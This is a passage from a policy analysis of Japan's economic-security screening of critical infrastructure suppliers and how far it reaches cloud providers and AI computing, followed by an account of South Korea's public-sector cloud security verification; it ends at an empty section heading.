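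A minister can object to a plan only if the facility is "highly likely to be used as a means for specified interference actions". The Act defines these as actions taken from outside Japan to interfere with the stable provision of the essential service, in connection with the introduction of the equipment or outsourced work on it.

This excludes an employee in Osaka who sabotages a system on his own initiative, because he is not acting from outside Japan. It also excludes a supplier that secretly copies customers' records while the service runs normally, because the copying does not interfere with the service's provision, although evidence of it would surely count against the supplier. A ministry lists a facility if it is "likely" to serve as a means of interference, but an objection requires that this be "highly likely", so a minister can't reject a control system merely because control systems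 are attractive targets.

The cabinet set out what ministers must consider in its Guiding Principles of 28 April 2023, which the Cabinet Office's briefing reproduces:

- whether a supplier, component maker or contractor is under strong foreign influence;
- whether the operator has assessed the risk of misuse and taken precautions that fit it;
- whether a supplier has sold vulnerable products, a contractor has done improper work, or either has broken Japanese law or international standards;
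- any other relevant information, such as past involvement in disruptive acts against Japan or friendly countries.

The principles don't ban any country's products, but they call for particular care with suppliers from countries under Japanese economic sanctions and with companies those countries strongly influence. They don't define "strong" influence or say how it should be weighed against good precautions. The cabinet reasoned that detailed criteria would help attackers and unclear ones would deter operators from sensible purchases, but the published criteria still leave ministers a lot of discretion.

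The test covers what an outsider could do to a Japanese service through a piece of equipment. It does not cover harm that the equipment's owner might do to people elsewhere.

### What suppliers and component makers disclose

The operator files the plan, but its suppliers provide much of the information. A Cabinet Office (2023) order for the financial sector gives the exact thresholds, which the general form in the briefing also uses.

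| Subject | What the filing must contain | If it changes before the system enters service |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Name, representative, address and country of incorporation | New notice and wait if the supplier's name or country changes |
| Shareholders | Name, nationality or country of incorporation, and voting share of everyone who directly holds 5% or more of the votes | Report afterwards if a new holder reaches 5%, or a holder reaches 25%, one-third or 50% |
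| Officers | Names, birth dates and nationalities of directors or their equivalents, with copies of passports or similar documents | Report afterwards |
| Business with foreign governments | The year, the bodies and their percentages, if public bodies of one country made up 25% or more of total sales in any of the last three business years | Report afterwards |
| Place of manufacture | Location of the factories or other sites that make the product | New notice and wait if the country changes |

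Makers of listed components must supply the same details. The Cabinet Office's pamphlet for contractors, *Outline of the Essential Infrastructure System* (2025), explains that maintenance contractors and their subcontractors must also supply them, but with the place where they will do the work instead of a factory's location.

The sales rule adds up a supplier's sales to all the public bodies of one country, including local governments, the central bank and political parties. A supplier that earned 15% of its sales from a foreign ministry of transport and 12% from the same country's central bank has a total of 27% and must disclose both. If the 12% came from another country's central bank, the supplier would disclose neither. Crossing the threshold doesn't disqualify a supplier.

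The shareholder rule has a more serious weakness because it covers only direct holdings. In 2016 a Chinese consortium bought 49% of Global Switch's parent company. Such a form for Global Switch would have listed the parent but not the consortium, and the ministry would have had to find out for itself who owned the parent. The ministry can ask for more information, and the operator's own precautions may include a contract that requires the supplier to disclose its "capital ties". But a supplier owned through a holding company can complete the basic form without naming the holding company's owners.

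### The precautions an operator describes

The operator must also tell the ministry what it has done to reduce the risk. The standard form has seventeen numbered measures for new equipment, in six groups:

- **Tampering.** The operator inspects the system for malicious code and tests it for vulnerabilities. It confirms that the supplier controls access to its factory and development systems, looks for unauthorized changes, and must cooperate with an investigation if someone finds or suspects one later.
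- **Support.** The supplier guarantees repairs and security fixes, and the operator has considered what to do if they stop.
- **Continuity.** The operator has backups, recovery procedures and a way to detect unauthorized access.
- **Past conduct.** The operator checks that the supplier has obeyed Japanese law and international standards for the last three years.
- **Foreign law.** The supplier must report if a foreign law, or an outsider's instructions, might cause it to break the contract. Even tacit instructions count.
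- **Disclosure.** The supplier must reveal its officers, capital ties, business plans, factories and the qualifications of the workers involved, and report changes.

Another twelve measures apply to outsourced work. They include keeping and checking logs, restricting access to design documents, training workers in cybersecurity at least once a year, and getting the operator's approval before each subcontract.

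The measure on foreign law addresses a risk that none of the HCF's public categories covers. But it only requires reporting, and a foreign court or security agency that gives a supplier a secret order may also forbid the supplier from telling its customers.

The operator ticks a box for each measure and attaches evidence, such as a contract or a manual. It only has to take measures in proportion to the risk, and it can tick a box for an equivalent precaution if it explains the substitution. So the ministry mostly checks documents rather than the security itself. Its officials can enter an operator's premises and inspect the books, and an operator that refuses faces a fine. The Act also lets the minister seek information and cooperation from suppliers, but it doesn't penalize them for refusing. A foreign supplier cooperates because its customer can't complete the filing otherwise.

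### A grid company replaces its control system

Suppose one of the ten regional grid companies wants to replace its network control system with a German vendor's product and have it in service on 1 November 2027. The company must file a plan because it is a designated operator and grid control systems are listed as critical facilities for electricity.

The listed components of a grid control system include its monitoring and operation servers, operating systems and control software. If the servers come from a Taiwanese manufacturer and the operating system from an American one, both must supply the details in the table, as the German vendor does. If the vendor will also maintain the system, the company must file a second plan for that work, which in principle covers every level of subcontractor. The company may also need to change any maintenance plan it filed for the old system.

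In the Cabinet Office's flowchart, the company signs the contract before filing, so a careful buyer would agree with the vendor in advance on who pays if the ministry objects. The date of introduction is the day the system is ready for service, after it has been designed, assembled and installed, so an objection could come after the company has spent most of the money.

The grid company consults the ministry in the spring and files on 1 June. The timetable then works as follows.

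The company ordinarily has to wait 30 days after the minister receives the plan, until the start of July, before putting the system into service. The minister can shorten the wait if the purchase is too minor to need screening or if the review finds no high likelihood of misuse.

If the ministry needs longer, it can extend the wait to at most four months from receipt, in this case to about 1 October. The company filed early enough to keep its launch date even with the full extension.

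For example, if the ministry finds that a subcontractor with remote access to the system is under the strong influence of a sanctioned state, and concludes that misuse is highly likely, the minister can recommend that the company change the plan, take other precautions or suspend the project. Before doing so, the minister must consult the prime minister and the heads of other relevant government bodies.

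The company has ten days to reply, either accepting or giving its reasons for refusing. If it accepts and replaces the subcontractor, it files the amended plan and can go ahead without waiting for the rest of the period.

If the company doesn't reply, or refuses without good grounds, the minister can order it to make the change or suspend the project. The order must come before the waiting period ends, so to keep this option open, the ministry has to send its recommendation early enough to allow for the ten-day reply. The Act exempts these orders from the parts of Japan's Administrative Procedure Act that normally entitle a company to a hearing or a chance to explain itself before an adverse decision.

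In an emergency, the company could install first and file afterwards. It would have to show that the service was failing or about to fail, that it had not created the emergency to avoid screening, that the installation was necessary and that no suitable alternative existed. Replacing servers that an attacker had wiped would plausibly qualify.

### Penalties

Anyone who introduces a critical facility without notice, files a false plan, starts before the waiting period ends or disobeys an order faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 1 million yen, or both. The same penalties apply to an operator's staff if they accept a recommendation and then ignore it. The company can also receive the fine. Refusing an inspection or failing to report a lesser change carries a fine of up to 300,000 yen.

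A fine of one million yen, about $6,300, is too small to deter a grid company. The prison term is a more serious deterrent because it threatens the people who sign the forms. Operators also depend on their ministries for many other licenses and approvals, so few would want to openly defy a ministry over a supplier. Suppliers face none of these penalties for selling a risky product, but they lose the sale and perhaps other Japanese customers who hear about it.

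### After the system is running

Reviewers of a plan can't foresee what will later happen to a supplier. The Act deals with this partly by letting the minister revisit an approved system if "a shift in the international situation or other changes in circumstances" makes misuse highly likely. The minister can then recommend an inspection, a different maintenance contractor or other necessary measures, and can follow up with an order. The Act doesn't mention removing the equipment, though "other necessary measures" could presumably include it.

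A minister can use this power only if circumstances have changed, which protects operators from a ministry that merely changes its mind. As the Act is worded, the minister also can't use it on a system that predates the scheme unless the operator has since filed a plan for the system's maintenance.

The duty to report changes is weaker once equipment is in service. Suppose a company controlled by a foreign state buys the German vendor in 2029. If the vendor only supplied the system, the grid company doesn't have to tell the ministry, because after introduction it must report only changes to the type, name or functions of components. If the vendor also maintains the system, the grid company must report the new shareholder, because the duty to report a contractor's details lasts as long as the maintenance contract. Even then, it reports after the sale and doesn't have to suspend the work.

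Australia's HCF is stricter on this point, at least on paper, because it requires a certified provider to report a harmful change of ownership in advance. Japan examines a supplier closely when the operator buys and much less afterwards, so its approach is better suited to catching hidden defects in a product than to catching a change in who owns a trusted company.

### The record since May 2024

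The ministries designated 210 operators on 16 November 2023, six months before the duty to notify began. They later added nine and removed four, bringing the total to 215 as of 1 March 2025, according to a shorter edition of the Cabinet Office briefing. Screening in the port sector had not yet started at that date.

The Cabinet Office published both editions in April 2025, almost eleven months after screening began. Neither edition gives the number of plans that operators had filed or the number of reviews that took longer than 30 days. They also don't report that ministers issued any recommendations or orders, though ministers may have done so.

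The longer edition shows that officials had seen enough filings to identify common mistakes. Operators left out product names and model numbers, gave a period of several months instead of a date, or forgot to say when they had checked a supplier's shareholders. Some gave the address of a supplier's head office instead of the address on the company register. Others described precautions without making clear which supplier had taken them. These are all clerical errors, so they don't show whether the screening has found a dangerous product.

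Even a complete count of recommendations would be hard to interpret. The Cabinet Office encourages operators to consult their ministry before filing, and an operator that senses doubts about a vendor at that stage can choose another before it files. Some will avoid a doubtful vendor without asking. A scheme that never produced an order could be deterring bad purchases, or it could be collecting paperwork without affecting what operators buy. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how often plans changed during consultation.

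### The burden on business

Operators and their suppliers have two main grounds for complaint: the amount of paperwork and the uncertain outcome. One control system may have half a dozen listed components, each from a maker with its own shareholders, directors and factories. A director in California may have to provide a passport copy so that a Japanese utility can replace its servers. Baker McKenzie's *Japan*, a law firm alert, warned overseas suppliers to expect requests for personal information about officers and shareholders, and pressure to sign additional agreements on risk.

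Delays can be a greater burden on operators than the paperwork. In one of the Cabinet Office's cautionary examples, an operator files shortly before a launch planned for 1 September, gets the plan back because of formal defects, and misses its date. In another, the operator files on time, but its supplier has not sent the documents it promised, so the ministry can't start the review and the operator bears the consequences of the supplier's delay.

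The government's answer has been to make compliance easier while keeping the duty itself. It held explanatory meetings in eight cities during the six months before screening began, and published technical guides. Its other concessions affect what operators and suppliers have to submit:

- Suppliers can send sensitive details, including officers' birth dates, nationalities and passport copies, directly to the ministry. The operator still has to collect the officers' names and the shareholders' names and percentages.
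- Operators can replace a listed precaution with an equivalent one.
- Operators can leave out most of the details about a subcontractor if they keep track of its work and confirm that it restricts access to its workplace and audits for improper activity. They must still give its name, address and country of incorporation.
- Operators can skip eight of the measures for a component that is a cloud service on ISMAP, the government's register of security-assessed clouds.

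Direct submission helps a supplier that doesn't want to show its directors' passports to a customer, but it hardly reduces the work. It also leaves the operator responsible for a filing it can't fully see, so the Cabinet Office advises operators to confirm that the supplier's documents have arrived before submitting the plan.

The subcontractor exemption saves more effort but leaves the ministry with less information. The ministry does not learn who the shareholders and officers are at firms far down a maintenance chain, and an attacker seeking remote access to a power grid might well start with a small firm there. But documenting the directors of every such firm would take operators a lot of time, and the ministry would struggle to read all the forms. The exemption still requires the operator to control the subcontractor's access and check its work, which probably protects the grid better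 than collecting directors' names would.

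## Whether Japan's screening reaches clouds and AI systems

Many of the systems that Japan screens are now hosted on rented computers. ESPA, the Act that governs the screening, therefore reaches some clouds through their customers. No company becomes a designated operator by running a cloud or a data center, and the June 2026 amendment did not change that.

### How a cloud comes under review

An operator must give notice by filing a plan for a critical facility even if someone else owns it, according to the question-and-answer guide from the Cabinet Office (内閣府), *経済安全保障推進法の特定社会基盤役務の安定的な提供の確保に関する制度の解説* (2024). The supplier is whoever makes or provides the facility in working order, which for rented equipment usually means the owner.

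Suppose a large bank moves its deposit and transfer system to an American cloud. The Cabinet Secretariat's (内閣官房) *特定社会基盤役務の安定的な提供の確保に関する制度の運用開始に向けた検討状況について* (2023) has a draft table of screened equipment that lists the components of such a system, including applications, operating systems, servers and network equipment. If a software company builds the system and the cloud only provides the underlying servers and operating systems, the cloud is a component of the critical facility. If the cloud provider sells the complete banking system as an online service, that service is itself the critical facility. In both cases, the bank has to report on the provider's shareholders, directors and large foreign-government customers, as it would for a server manufacturer.

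Like any supplier, the provider has no filing duty of its own, and the Cabinet Office only asks suppliers to cooperate in its pamphlet for them, *基幹インフラ制度の届出にご協力ください* (2024). If a provider withholds a detail, the bank has to show that it tried hard enough to find out. The ministry then decides case by case, generally taking the missing information into account in its review. A hyperscaler could therefore withhold details, but its customer would risk a worse result.

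The form's gap on indirect owners extends to directors. If the supplier is a hyperscaler's Japanese subsidiary, the bank doesn't have to name the American parent's directors. The government is trying to fix part of this. 内閣官房's *第３回基幹インフラに関する検討会合 議事のポイント・検討会合資料* (2026), a set of papers for an expert meeting in July, includes a draft revision of the cabinet's guidelines. The revision would state explicitly that ministries may ask for more than the form requires, such as about a supplier's capital structure or the nationality of the people doing the work.

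The same papers describe a draft order that covers cloud services directly. An operator whose critical facility is a cloud service would have to name the cloud region where it runs. An operator that keeps components in a data center would have to give the data center's address and the name of the data-center company. The government planned to bring the order into force in the winter of 2026–27. Ministries would then learn which buildings essential services depend on, although the summary of the draft mentions no requirement to identify the data-center company's owners.

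The existing form also records where a facility is located separately from where people operate or manage it. For a payment system with servers in Tokyo and operators in Singapore, the form must list both places, which gives the ministry some information about control from abroad.

But the review covers only the bank's system and the services that support it. If an AI developer rents all the remaining machines in the same region to train a model, neither the developer nor the provider has to file anything.

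In telecommunications as well, the Japanese state has to rely on the customer's contract to impose requirements on a cloud provider. In September 2023 the communications ministry extended its technical standards to other companies' equipment, including cloud equipment, when a telecom company uses it to run core network functions in software. 総務省's *パブリッククラウド利用に関する技術検討作業班の進め方* (2025), a ministry paper on the use of public clouds, notes that the legal duties fall on the telecom company and not directly on the cloud provider.

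### Who is designated

By the end of July 2025, ministries had designated 257 operators in 15 sectors. They received 972 filings between the start of screening in May 2024 and the end of March 2025, according to 経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議's *経済安全保障の更なる推進に向けた提言* (2026), a set of proposals from the government's expert panel on economic security law. The panel gives no count of recommendations or orders.

The panel's list of sectors includes neither clouds nor data centers. The closest sector is telecommunications, where a company qualifies under the 2023 draft if it owns major fixed-line networks, holds at least 10% of international undersea cable circuits, has an approved plan for a 5G mobile network, or runs a very large messaging service. A company that only provides cloud or data-center services would meet none of these criteria.

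Some telecom companies designated under these criteria probably own data centers too, but their duties apply only to the listed equipment of the listed business. For telecoms, that means the systems that switch traffic, control the network, identify subscribers, manage undersea cables or deliver messages. The list does not include a hall of AI chips that a carrier rents to outside customers.

Corporate ties make little difference here. NTT Data, Anthropic's prospective host in Osaka, belongs to a telecom group, but a designation covers one company and doesn't extend to others in its group. If a designated NTT network company put its control system in a data hall run by NTT Data, it could not rely on the exemption for equipment it supplies to itself, because the guide extends that exemption to an operator's subsidiaries but not to its parent or sister companies.

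### What the June 2026 amendment changed

Parliament passed the amendment on 10 June 2026 and the government promulgated it a week later. It adds only one sector, medical services, and does not add data centers. The new sector covers the public body that runs Japan's systems for sharing health records, managing electronic prescriptions and checking patients' insurance, along with some large hospitals. The health ministry is considering the country's 88 advanced-treatment hospitals and expects to begin with at least one in each region. Screening in this sector must start by mid-December 2027.

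The panel wants the list of hospital equipment to draw on electronic records and the systems used in surgery and intensive care, so a hospital's move to the cloud could become subject to screening. Including the sector gives ministries more customers through which to examine a cloud provider, but it places no new duty on the provider itself.

Another change concerns operators that build their own systems. The Act exempts a critical facility that an operator or its subsidiary supplies, on the theory that a company is unlikely to sabotage itself. But an operator might write the application itself and run it on other companies' servers, operating systems and middleware (software that sits between the operating system and the application). The old text left it unclear whether the operator then had to file. Some operators did file, naming the maker of a component as the supplier of the whole facility.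 Others in the industry objected that this didn't match their contracts and made a component maker answer for the entire system.

The panel reasoned that outsiders could still interfere through the purchased parts. The amended Act therefore makes clear that an operator must file when others supply certain components, even if the operator assembles the facility itself. This provision must take effect within six months of promulgation, by mid-December 2026.

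The duty concerns components of a *critical facility*, so the first step is still to ask whether an AI data center that a telecom company builds for itself contains one. The new wording doesn't cover the company merely because nearly all of the data center's valuable parts come from outside suppliers.

Suppose a mobile carrier builds a 100 MW site, rents 95 MW to an AI developer, and uses the rest for software that controls its own network. The carrier has to file for the control software and the listed components it runs on, such as servers and operating systems from other makers, but not for the developer's chips. If the site's power or management software serves both parts, the ministry could reasonably ask, in order to protect phone service, how the carrier keeps the tenant away from the control system.

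An AI system can also be part of the screened equipment. If the carrier used an AI model to route traffic, the model would most naturally count as part of the control application, and the ministry would want to know who supplied it and whether anyone had tampered with it. Testing for malicious code is hard in ordinary software and much harder in a model, because a model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that no inspector can read line by line.

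Card companies commonly use machine learning to spot fraud, and fraud detection is on the credit card sector's current list of critical facilities. In the July papers, the industry ministry proposes to keep it there only if its failure could disrupt payments, for instance because it directly decides whether a payment goes through. A model that blocks purchases would remain subject to screening, while one that flags suspicious purchases for staff to check later would probably drop out. This test sorts AI systems by what would stop working if they failed, which is a sensible way to protect payments. But it would rank the world's most capable model below a simple fraud filter if no essential service depended on that model.

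### The resolutions on Claude Mythos

The cabinet committees of both houses addressed frontier AI in resolutions passed alongside the amendment bill, the lower house's on 15 May and the upper house's on 9 June. The Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) reproduces both in its record of the debate, *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* (2026). In the third item of each, the committees name Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as an example of increasingly advanced AI that could be used in cyberattacks, and tell the government to strengthen protection in each infrastructure sector and to consider whether the screening system can respond adequately.

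Such resolutions aren't legally binding. These two have more weight than usual because the lower house also added a clause to the bill requiring the government to promptly review what else it needs to prevent threats to national security in economic activity. In the resolutions, lawmakers ask the government to cover AI-driven attacks in that review and to follow it with legislation if necessary.

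Onoda, the minister for economic security, answered on 15 May that screening would work alongside a new cyber defense law and the laws that already regulate each sector. The Cabinet Office would receive information about software vulnerabilities from the National Cybersecurity Office and use it when reviewing plans. Where necessary, ministers would also make recommendations about systems already in service.

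The resolutions and the answer address AI only as a weapon against infrastructure. They don't cover AI as equipment inside it, or where and on what terms a model like Mythos runs. Nothing in them applies to the planned Osaka site.

Even against attacks, the scheme has a limited role because it covers only interference connected with the purchase or outsourced maintenance of a critical facility. The Cabinet Office's guide gives the example of someone who learns of a weakness from a supplier and uses it to plant a virus. If an attacker with no link to the supplier used AI to find the same weakness independently, that would seem not to count as such interference. Screening can still make the attack less likely to succeed by pushing operators to test and back up their systems. AI that finds flaws quickly will also give reviewers more evidence about which suppliers sell vulnerable products.

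The cyber defense law is better suited to the problem. From 1 October 2026, it requires infrastructure operators to register important computers with the government and report attacks on them, according to *サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026), a guide by the law firm 三宅法律事務所. The firm warns companies not to assume that they must register merely because they do business with an infrastructure operator. That warning applies to a cloud provider that only serves such operators, so under this law too the state deals mainly with the customer.

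### Subsidies for clouds as a critical product

ESPA also reaches computing through funding. Under Chapter II, the government designates "specified critical products", which are goods the country can't do without and for which it depends too much on foreign suppliers. It then supports companies that make the supply more secure. In December 2022 it put cloud programs on the first list, along with semiconductors, batteries and fertilizer. The list now has 16 products.

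In 経済産業省's *インターネットその他の高度情報通信ネットワークを通じて電子計算機（入出力装置を含む。）を他人の情報処理の用に供するシステムに用いるプログラムに係る安定供給確保を図るための取組方針* (2023), the industry ministry's supply policy for cloud programs, the legal term for a cloud program means a program used in a system that offers computers over a network for other people's data processing. Because the data processing must be for other people, a company that rents AI machines to customers fits the definition easily, while a developer that trains only its own models on its own machines would have trouble fitting it.

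A company that wants support submits a supply plan to the responsible minister. If the minister certifies the plan, the company can receive a subsidy or other help, such as cheaper loans. By 24 December 2025, ministers had certified 135 plans, with subsidies totaling up to 1.44 trillion yen (about $9 billion) out of budgets of about 2.55 trillion yen. These totals cover all products, and the panel gives no separate figure for cloud programs or AI computing.

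The company must carry out its plan and report on it every year. For some products, the government has since added a condition that applicants take steps to keep their technology from leaking. The panel lists these products, which include semiconductors, batteries and aircraft parts but not cloud programs.

That condition is still the most useful precedent in the chapter for AI governance. The government wanted public money to come with protection for valuable technology, so it wrote that protection into the certification requirements. It could presumably do the same for subsidized AI computing, for example by requiring operators to protect customers' model weights against theft. But a company that dislikes the condition can decline the money. The companies with the largest models have the least need of a Japanese subsidy, and a program meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers is poorly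 suited to an American developer or hyperscaler.

The 2026 amendment gives ministers more options when a supply appears to be at risk. According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) summary, *経済安全保障推進法等の改正概要（サプライチェーン強靱化）について* (2026), they may ask a wide range of parties, including investors and lenders, for information or cooperation. They could do so, for example, when an important supplier plans to move abroad or is about to be sold, but the summary mentions no power to stop the sale.

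If private supply fails altogether, the Act lets the state buy a plant and its equipment and hire a company to run them. As the owner, the state could set almost any terms of use. But this power is a last resort for shortages, and Japan's AI data centers are not short of private investors.

### Data rules planned for 2027

The proposal most likely to put duties on data-center companies themselves comes from a separate debate about data. In May 2025 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for measures, including legislation, to stop data centers and clouds from shutting down or leaking data to countries of concern. *経済安全保障推進法の2026年以降改正に向けた動向* (松本, 鈴木 and 石川, 2025) traces how this demand entered the government's economic plan and then the expert panel's agenda.

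The panel's January 2026 proposals cover three kinds of data. For data that keeps essential services running, the panel recommended better use of the existing screening, which led to the draft order on cloud regions and data-center names. For sensitive personal data, such as genomes, medical records and locations, it wanted new controls because Japan's privacy law protects individuals and was not written with foreign intelligence services in mind. It also considered the large volume of data held in data centers and clouds, whatever its subject.

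On this last subject, the panel suggested that providers might have to guard against leaks and losses, including those that come through their own suppliers. It also suggested that the government might collect information from providers about their business, including where in Japan their data centers are. A regulator that wanted to set conditions on frontier compute would first need this kind of information, to know which sites exist and who runs them.

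The panel warned that the rules for both measures should not unduly hold back the construction of data centers, which Japan wants. It called for further careful study, and the minister repeated this call in April. The June amendment did not include these measures.

The personal-data part has moved faster. RYT9, relaying a Kyodo report of 5 October 2026, writes that the government aims to submit a bill to the ordinary session of parliament in 2027. Organizations with large amounts of sensitive personal data would have to notify the state before passing it to a third party. Whether an organization is covered would depend on how much data it holds, and the rule would probably apply to several hundred, including banks and hospitals. The government also plans to require notification when they store such data in an outside cloud or data center, and is considering reviewing whether each transfer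 should go ahead.

This resembles the infrastructure scheme but has a different trigger. A hospital that wanted to send patients' records to a foreign AI company for analysis might have to notify the state first, which could then review the recipient. But if the same company trained a model in Osaka on text and code containing no sensitive Japanese records, the bill as reported would give the state nothing to review.

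Experts were due to start discussing the bill in late October, including penalties for organizations that fail to notify. Kyodo's sources also expected them to discuss regulating data-center and cloud providers. If the bill includes this, ESPA would for the first time place duties on these companies as providers, regardless of who their customers are. The duties under discussion concern leaks, losses and the location of sites. Parliament would have to add any conditions on the AI models run at those sites.

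## Graded security verification of public-sector clouds in South Korea

South Korea examines cloud providers directly, whereas Japan reaches them through their customers. Like Australia, South Korea does so only for services sold to public bodies. For years those bodies have bought cloud services certified under the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP). The National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's main intelligence agency, is due to take over the security checks in 2027. The NIS has also drafted rules that would let foreign providers run part of a government cloud from abroad.

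### Two reviews for one sale

*Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026), traces CSAP to Article 23-2 of the Act on the Development of Cloud Computing and Protection of Users. State agencies and similar bodies must give certified services priority when they choose a cloud. The guide calls the certificate a de facto entry requirement, though it describes no ban on buying other services. The legal duty therefore falls on the buyer, as it does under Australia's internal security rules, and providers apply for certification so they can sell to these bodies.

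The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) issues the certificate, which is valid for five years. The Ministry of Science and ICT is in charge of the program. The NIS does a second review because it oversees public-sector cloud security.

Ko and colleagues describe the NIS review as a condition for getting the certificate, while Asia Economy's *Government Unifies Public Cloud Verification Process* describes it as a separate step afterwards. Either way, a provider has to satisfy two government bodies before it can sell, and companies have complained about the duplication.

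The rules are older than the certificate. *국정원, 보안 제품 국가·공공기관 납품 문호 확대* (방, 2026), a report on an NIS presentation, dates the first policy on public-sector clouds to December 2012. Officials then worried about customers sharing machines, administrators' powers and leaks. In May 2016 the government added standards for agencies that use private companies' clouds. In January 2023 it sorted public systems into high, medium and low grades by importance, with different security requirements for each.

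### What the grades demand

The medium grade matters most commercially, because it covers a great deal of ordinary government work that officials don't publish. Its requirements are also the ones that American providers have found hardest to meet. There are four:

- **Separation.** The provider must keep every system that serves public bodies physically apart from the systems that serve private customers. This includes the control plane, which manages the cloud.
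- **Location.** All the systems and all the people who operate them must be in Korea.
- **Encryption.** The provider must use encryption modules that have passed Korea's own validation program, known as KCMVP.
- **Equipment.** Security equipment must have passed the NIS's verification or the Korean version of Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products.

A hyperscaler typically runs its regions worldwide on common software, with engineers in several countries. To meet the medium grade, it would have to build a separate Korean cloud with its own control plane, staff it locally and replace some of its encryption and equipment, which is a lot of work to serve one country's public sector.

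The low grade is for systems that handle information the public may see. It allows logical separation, so an agency can share machines with private customers. High-grade data must be kept in a cloud inside a government-controlled facility. 방 reports this rule from the NIS's new draft, but also writes that the draft leaves the high grade unchanged, so the rule presumably already applies.

Software sold as an online service has its own conditions. *공공 클라우드 보안체계 전환까지 1년…SaaS 기업 대응 '골든타임'* (한, 2026) reports that 서정훈, a consultant at the cloud company Didim, told companies in July that they must store public bodies' data in Korea and have operating staff there. A company that builds its service on an American cloud must use a Korean region and also keep the servers for logins, logs and backups in the country. 서정훈 also advised companies with generative AI features to prevent outside developers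 from training models on what users type. This advice is close to a rule about AI models, but its purpose is to keep the agency's information from leaking.

### Foreign clouds at the low grade

The three largest American clouds have all received the low grade. Google and Microsoft received it first, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed in 2025, according to *문 열린 외산 클라우드, 발 묶인 공공시장* (한, 2026). The Korean providers Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and KT Cloud hold the medium grade and have led the public-sector market.

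Korean providers had expected a worse outcome when the ministry was preparing the grades. Naver and KT feared that Amazon and Microsoft would take the public market too, as Choi reported at the time in *Korean Cloud Companies Discuss Public Market Opening*. Resellers and small software companies quietly hoped for new business, and the resellers have gained some. In June 2026 the government's contracting system for digital services listed six infrastructure services based on AWS, four on Microsoft's Azure and four on Google Cloud, many of them offered by Korean companies such as Megazone Cloud, LG CNS and Bespin Global.

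A public body that uses an American cloud may have its contract with a Korean reseller. To impose a new condition on the hyperscaler through such a sale, Korea would have to write the condition into the verification of the underlying cloud or rely on the reseller to pass it on.

The same three American companies hold the upper certificate in Australia. A likely reason is that Australia let them keep their normal architecture, including some access for engineers abroad, whereas Korea's medium grade would have required them to rebuild the service. Hyperscalers seem more willing to sign demanding contracts than to redesign their clouds for a market of Korea's size.

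### The Daejeon fire and the move to private clouds

On 26 September 2025, workers at the government's data center in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries away from the computers when a battery caught fire. The fire destroyed a server room and stopped all 709 government systems housed at the center, and full recovery took 95 days. Two days after the fire started, the president told the National AI Strategy Committee to redesign how the state manages its information systems. The committee's February 2026 plan, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스·혁신 추진방향*, recounts these events.

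Under the plan, the government will keep confidential information in public data centers and move the rest to private clouds. 최 (2026), in *[ET시선] 공공 클라우드 전환, 보안·개방 해법 찾아야*, a newspaper column, reports that the government also intends to close the aging Daejeon center in 2030 and must relocate the 693 systems there. It began moving the first 50 to private clouds this year.

Under these decisions, a cloud verification scheme that once governed a modest market will determine who can host much of the Korean government's computing. Providers therefore have a stronger reason to accept the scheme's terms, and the government has a stronger reason to keep them acceptable because it needs the capacity.

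### One verifier from July 2027

On 20 April 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT and the NIS announced that a single NIS verification, due to start in July 2027, would replace the two reviews (박, 2026, *공공 클라우드 보안인증, 국정원 단일체제 일원화*).

The NIS will adopt only the essential items from CSAP and concentrate on technical security. CSAP assessors also looked at how a provider organized itself and managed its staff, and dropping some of those items should make verification quicker and cheaper. But a future condition on AI would partly concern a company's organization, such as who can approve a model's release or copy its weights, and the reform moves the scheme away from assessing such matters.

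The government intends to keep using the organizations that assess providers for CSAP, such as the Korea Association for ICT Promotion. A committee of officials and outside experts will review whether the NIS's results are fair. This is a sensible precaution when an intelligence agency controls access to a market, but its effectiveness will depend largely on how much of the NIS's reasoning the committee can see.

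CSAP will continue as a voluntary certificate for the private market, attached to Korea's general certificate for corporate information security. Providers that obtain a CSAP certificate before the changeover can use it in the public sector until its five-year term ends, so one issued in June 2027 would last until June 2032. 서정훈 therefore advised companies to get a CSAP certificate now instead of waiting for the new one.

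Agencies also have a reason to wait until the NIS publishes the detailed criteria, since a system they buy now could conflict with them. Some in the industry expect public bodies to delay moving to the cloud and keep running old server rooms. The NIS plans to publish its operating rules and a manual in the first half of 2027, which would give providers at most a few months with the final manual before the scheme starts.

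### From important systems to sensitive data

The old grades rank systems, while the new grades under the National Network Security Framework (N2SF) rank the data inside them. Korea generally used to keep government networks separate from the internet, which made it difficult for officials to use cloud software or AI. According to 한's July report, the government stopped requiring physical network separation in May 2026. Agencies now have to match their protections to the data.

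The high grade corresponds to the new confidential class, the medium grade to the sensitive class, and the low grade to the open class. The table follows 방's account of the NIS draft.

| Old grade | New class | Data in the class | Clouds an agency may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Confidential | Legal secrets; defense, diplomacy and security; criminal investigations and trials under way; data whose release would endanger lives or property | Public-private partnership clouds inside a facility under government control |
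| Medium | Sensitive | Audits and examinations; names and resident registration numbers; business information; logs and temporary backups | The above, or a private cloud that keeps the data on hardware reserved for public bodies |
| Low | Open | Everything else, including unpublished information after special treatment | Any of the above, or a private cloud that separates public and private customers logically |

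A public-private partnership cloud is a cloud that a company runs inside a government site. The existing center is in Daegu, at the branch of the agency that also ran the Daejeon site.

Grades and classes correspond only approximately, because one system can hold data of several classes. Suppose a city runs one building-permit system. The approved plans may be open, the applicants' registration numbers are sensitive, and a few files may concern military sites. The city can split the system, or treat everything as confidential and keep it in a government building. 최's November column warns that a small amount of highly classified information could keep a whole system off private clouds, and that public data centers have limited room for such systems.

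Officials also have a personal reason to classify data higher than necessary, since they may have to answer for a leak but nobody blames them for excessive caution. 박 (2026), in *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련…공공 AI·클라우드 활성화 기대*, reports that many agencies overclassify in this way, and that the NIS wants to limit their discretion with a classification guide full of worked examples. The NIS is modelling the guide on an American federal one and aims to send agencies a draft by the end of 2026.

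How agencies classify their data matters as much to a provider as the security rules do. If agencies mark most of their data confidential, foreign providers will gain little from looser rules on sensitive data.

### The draft guideline

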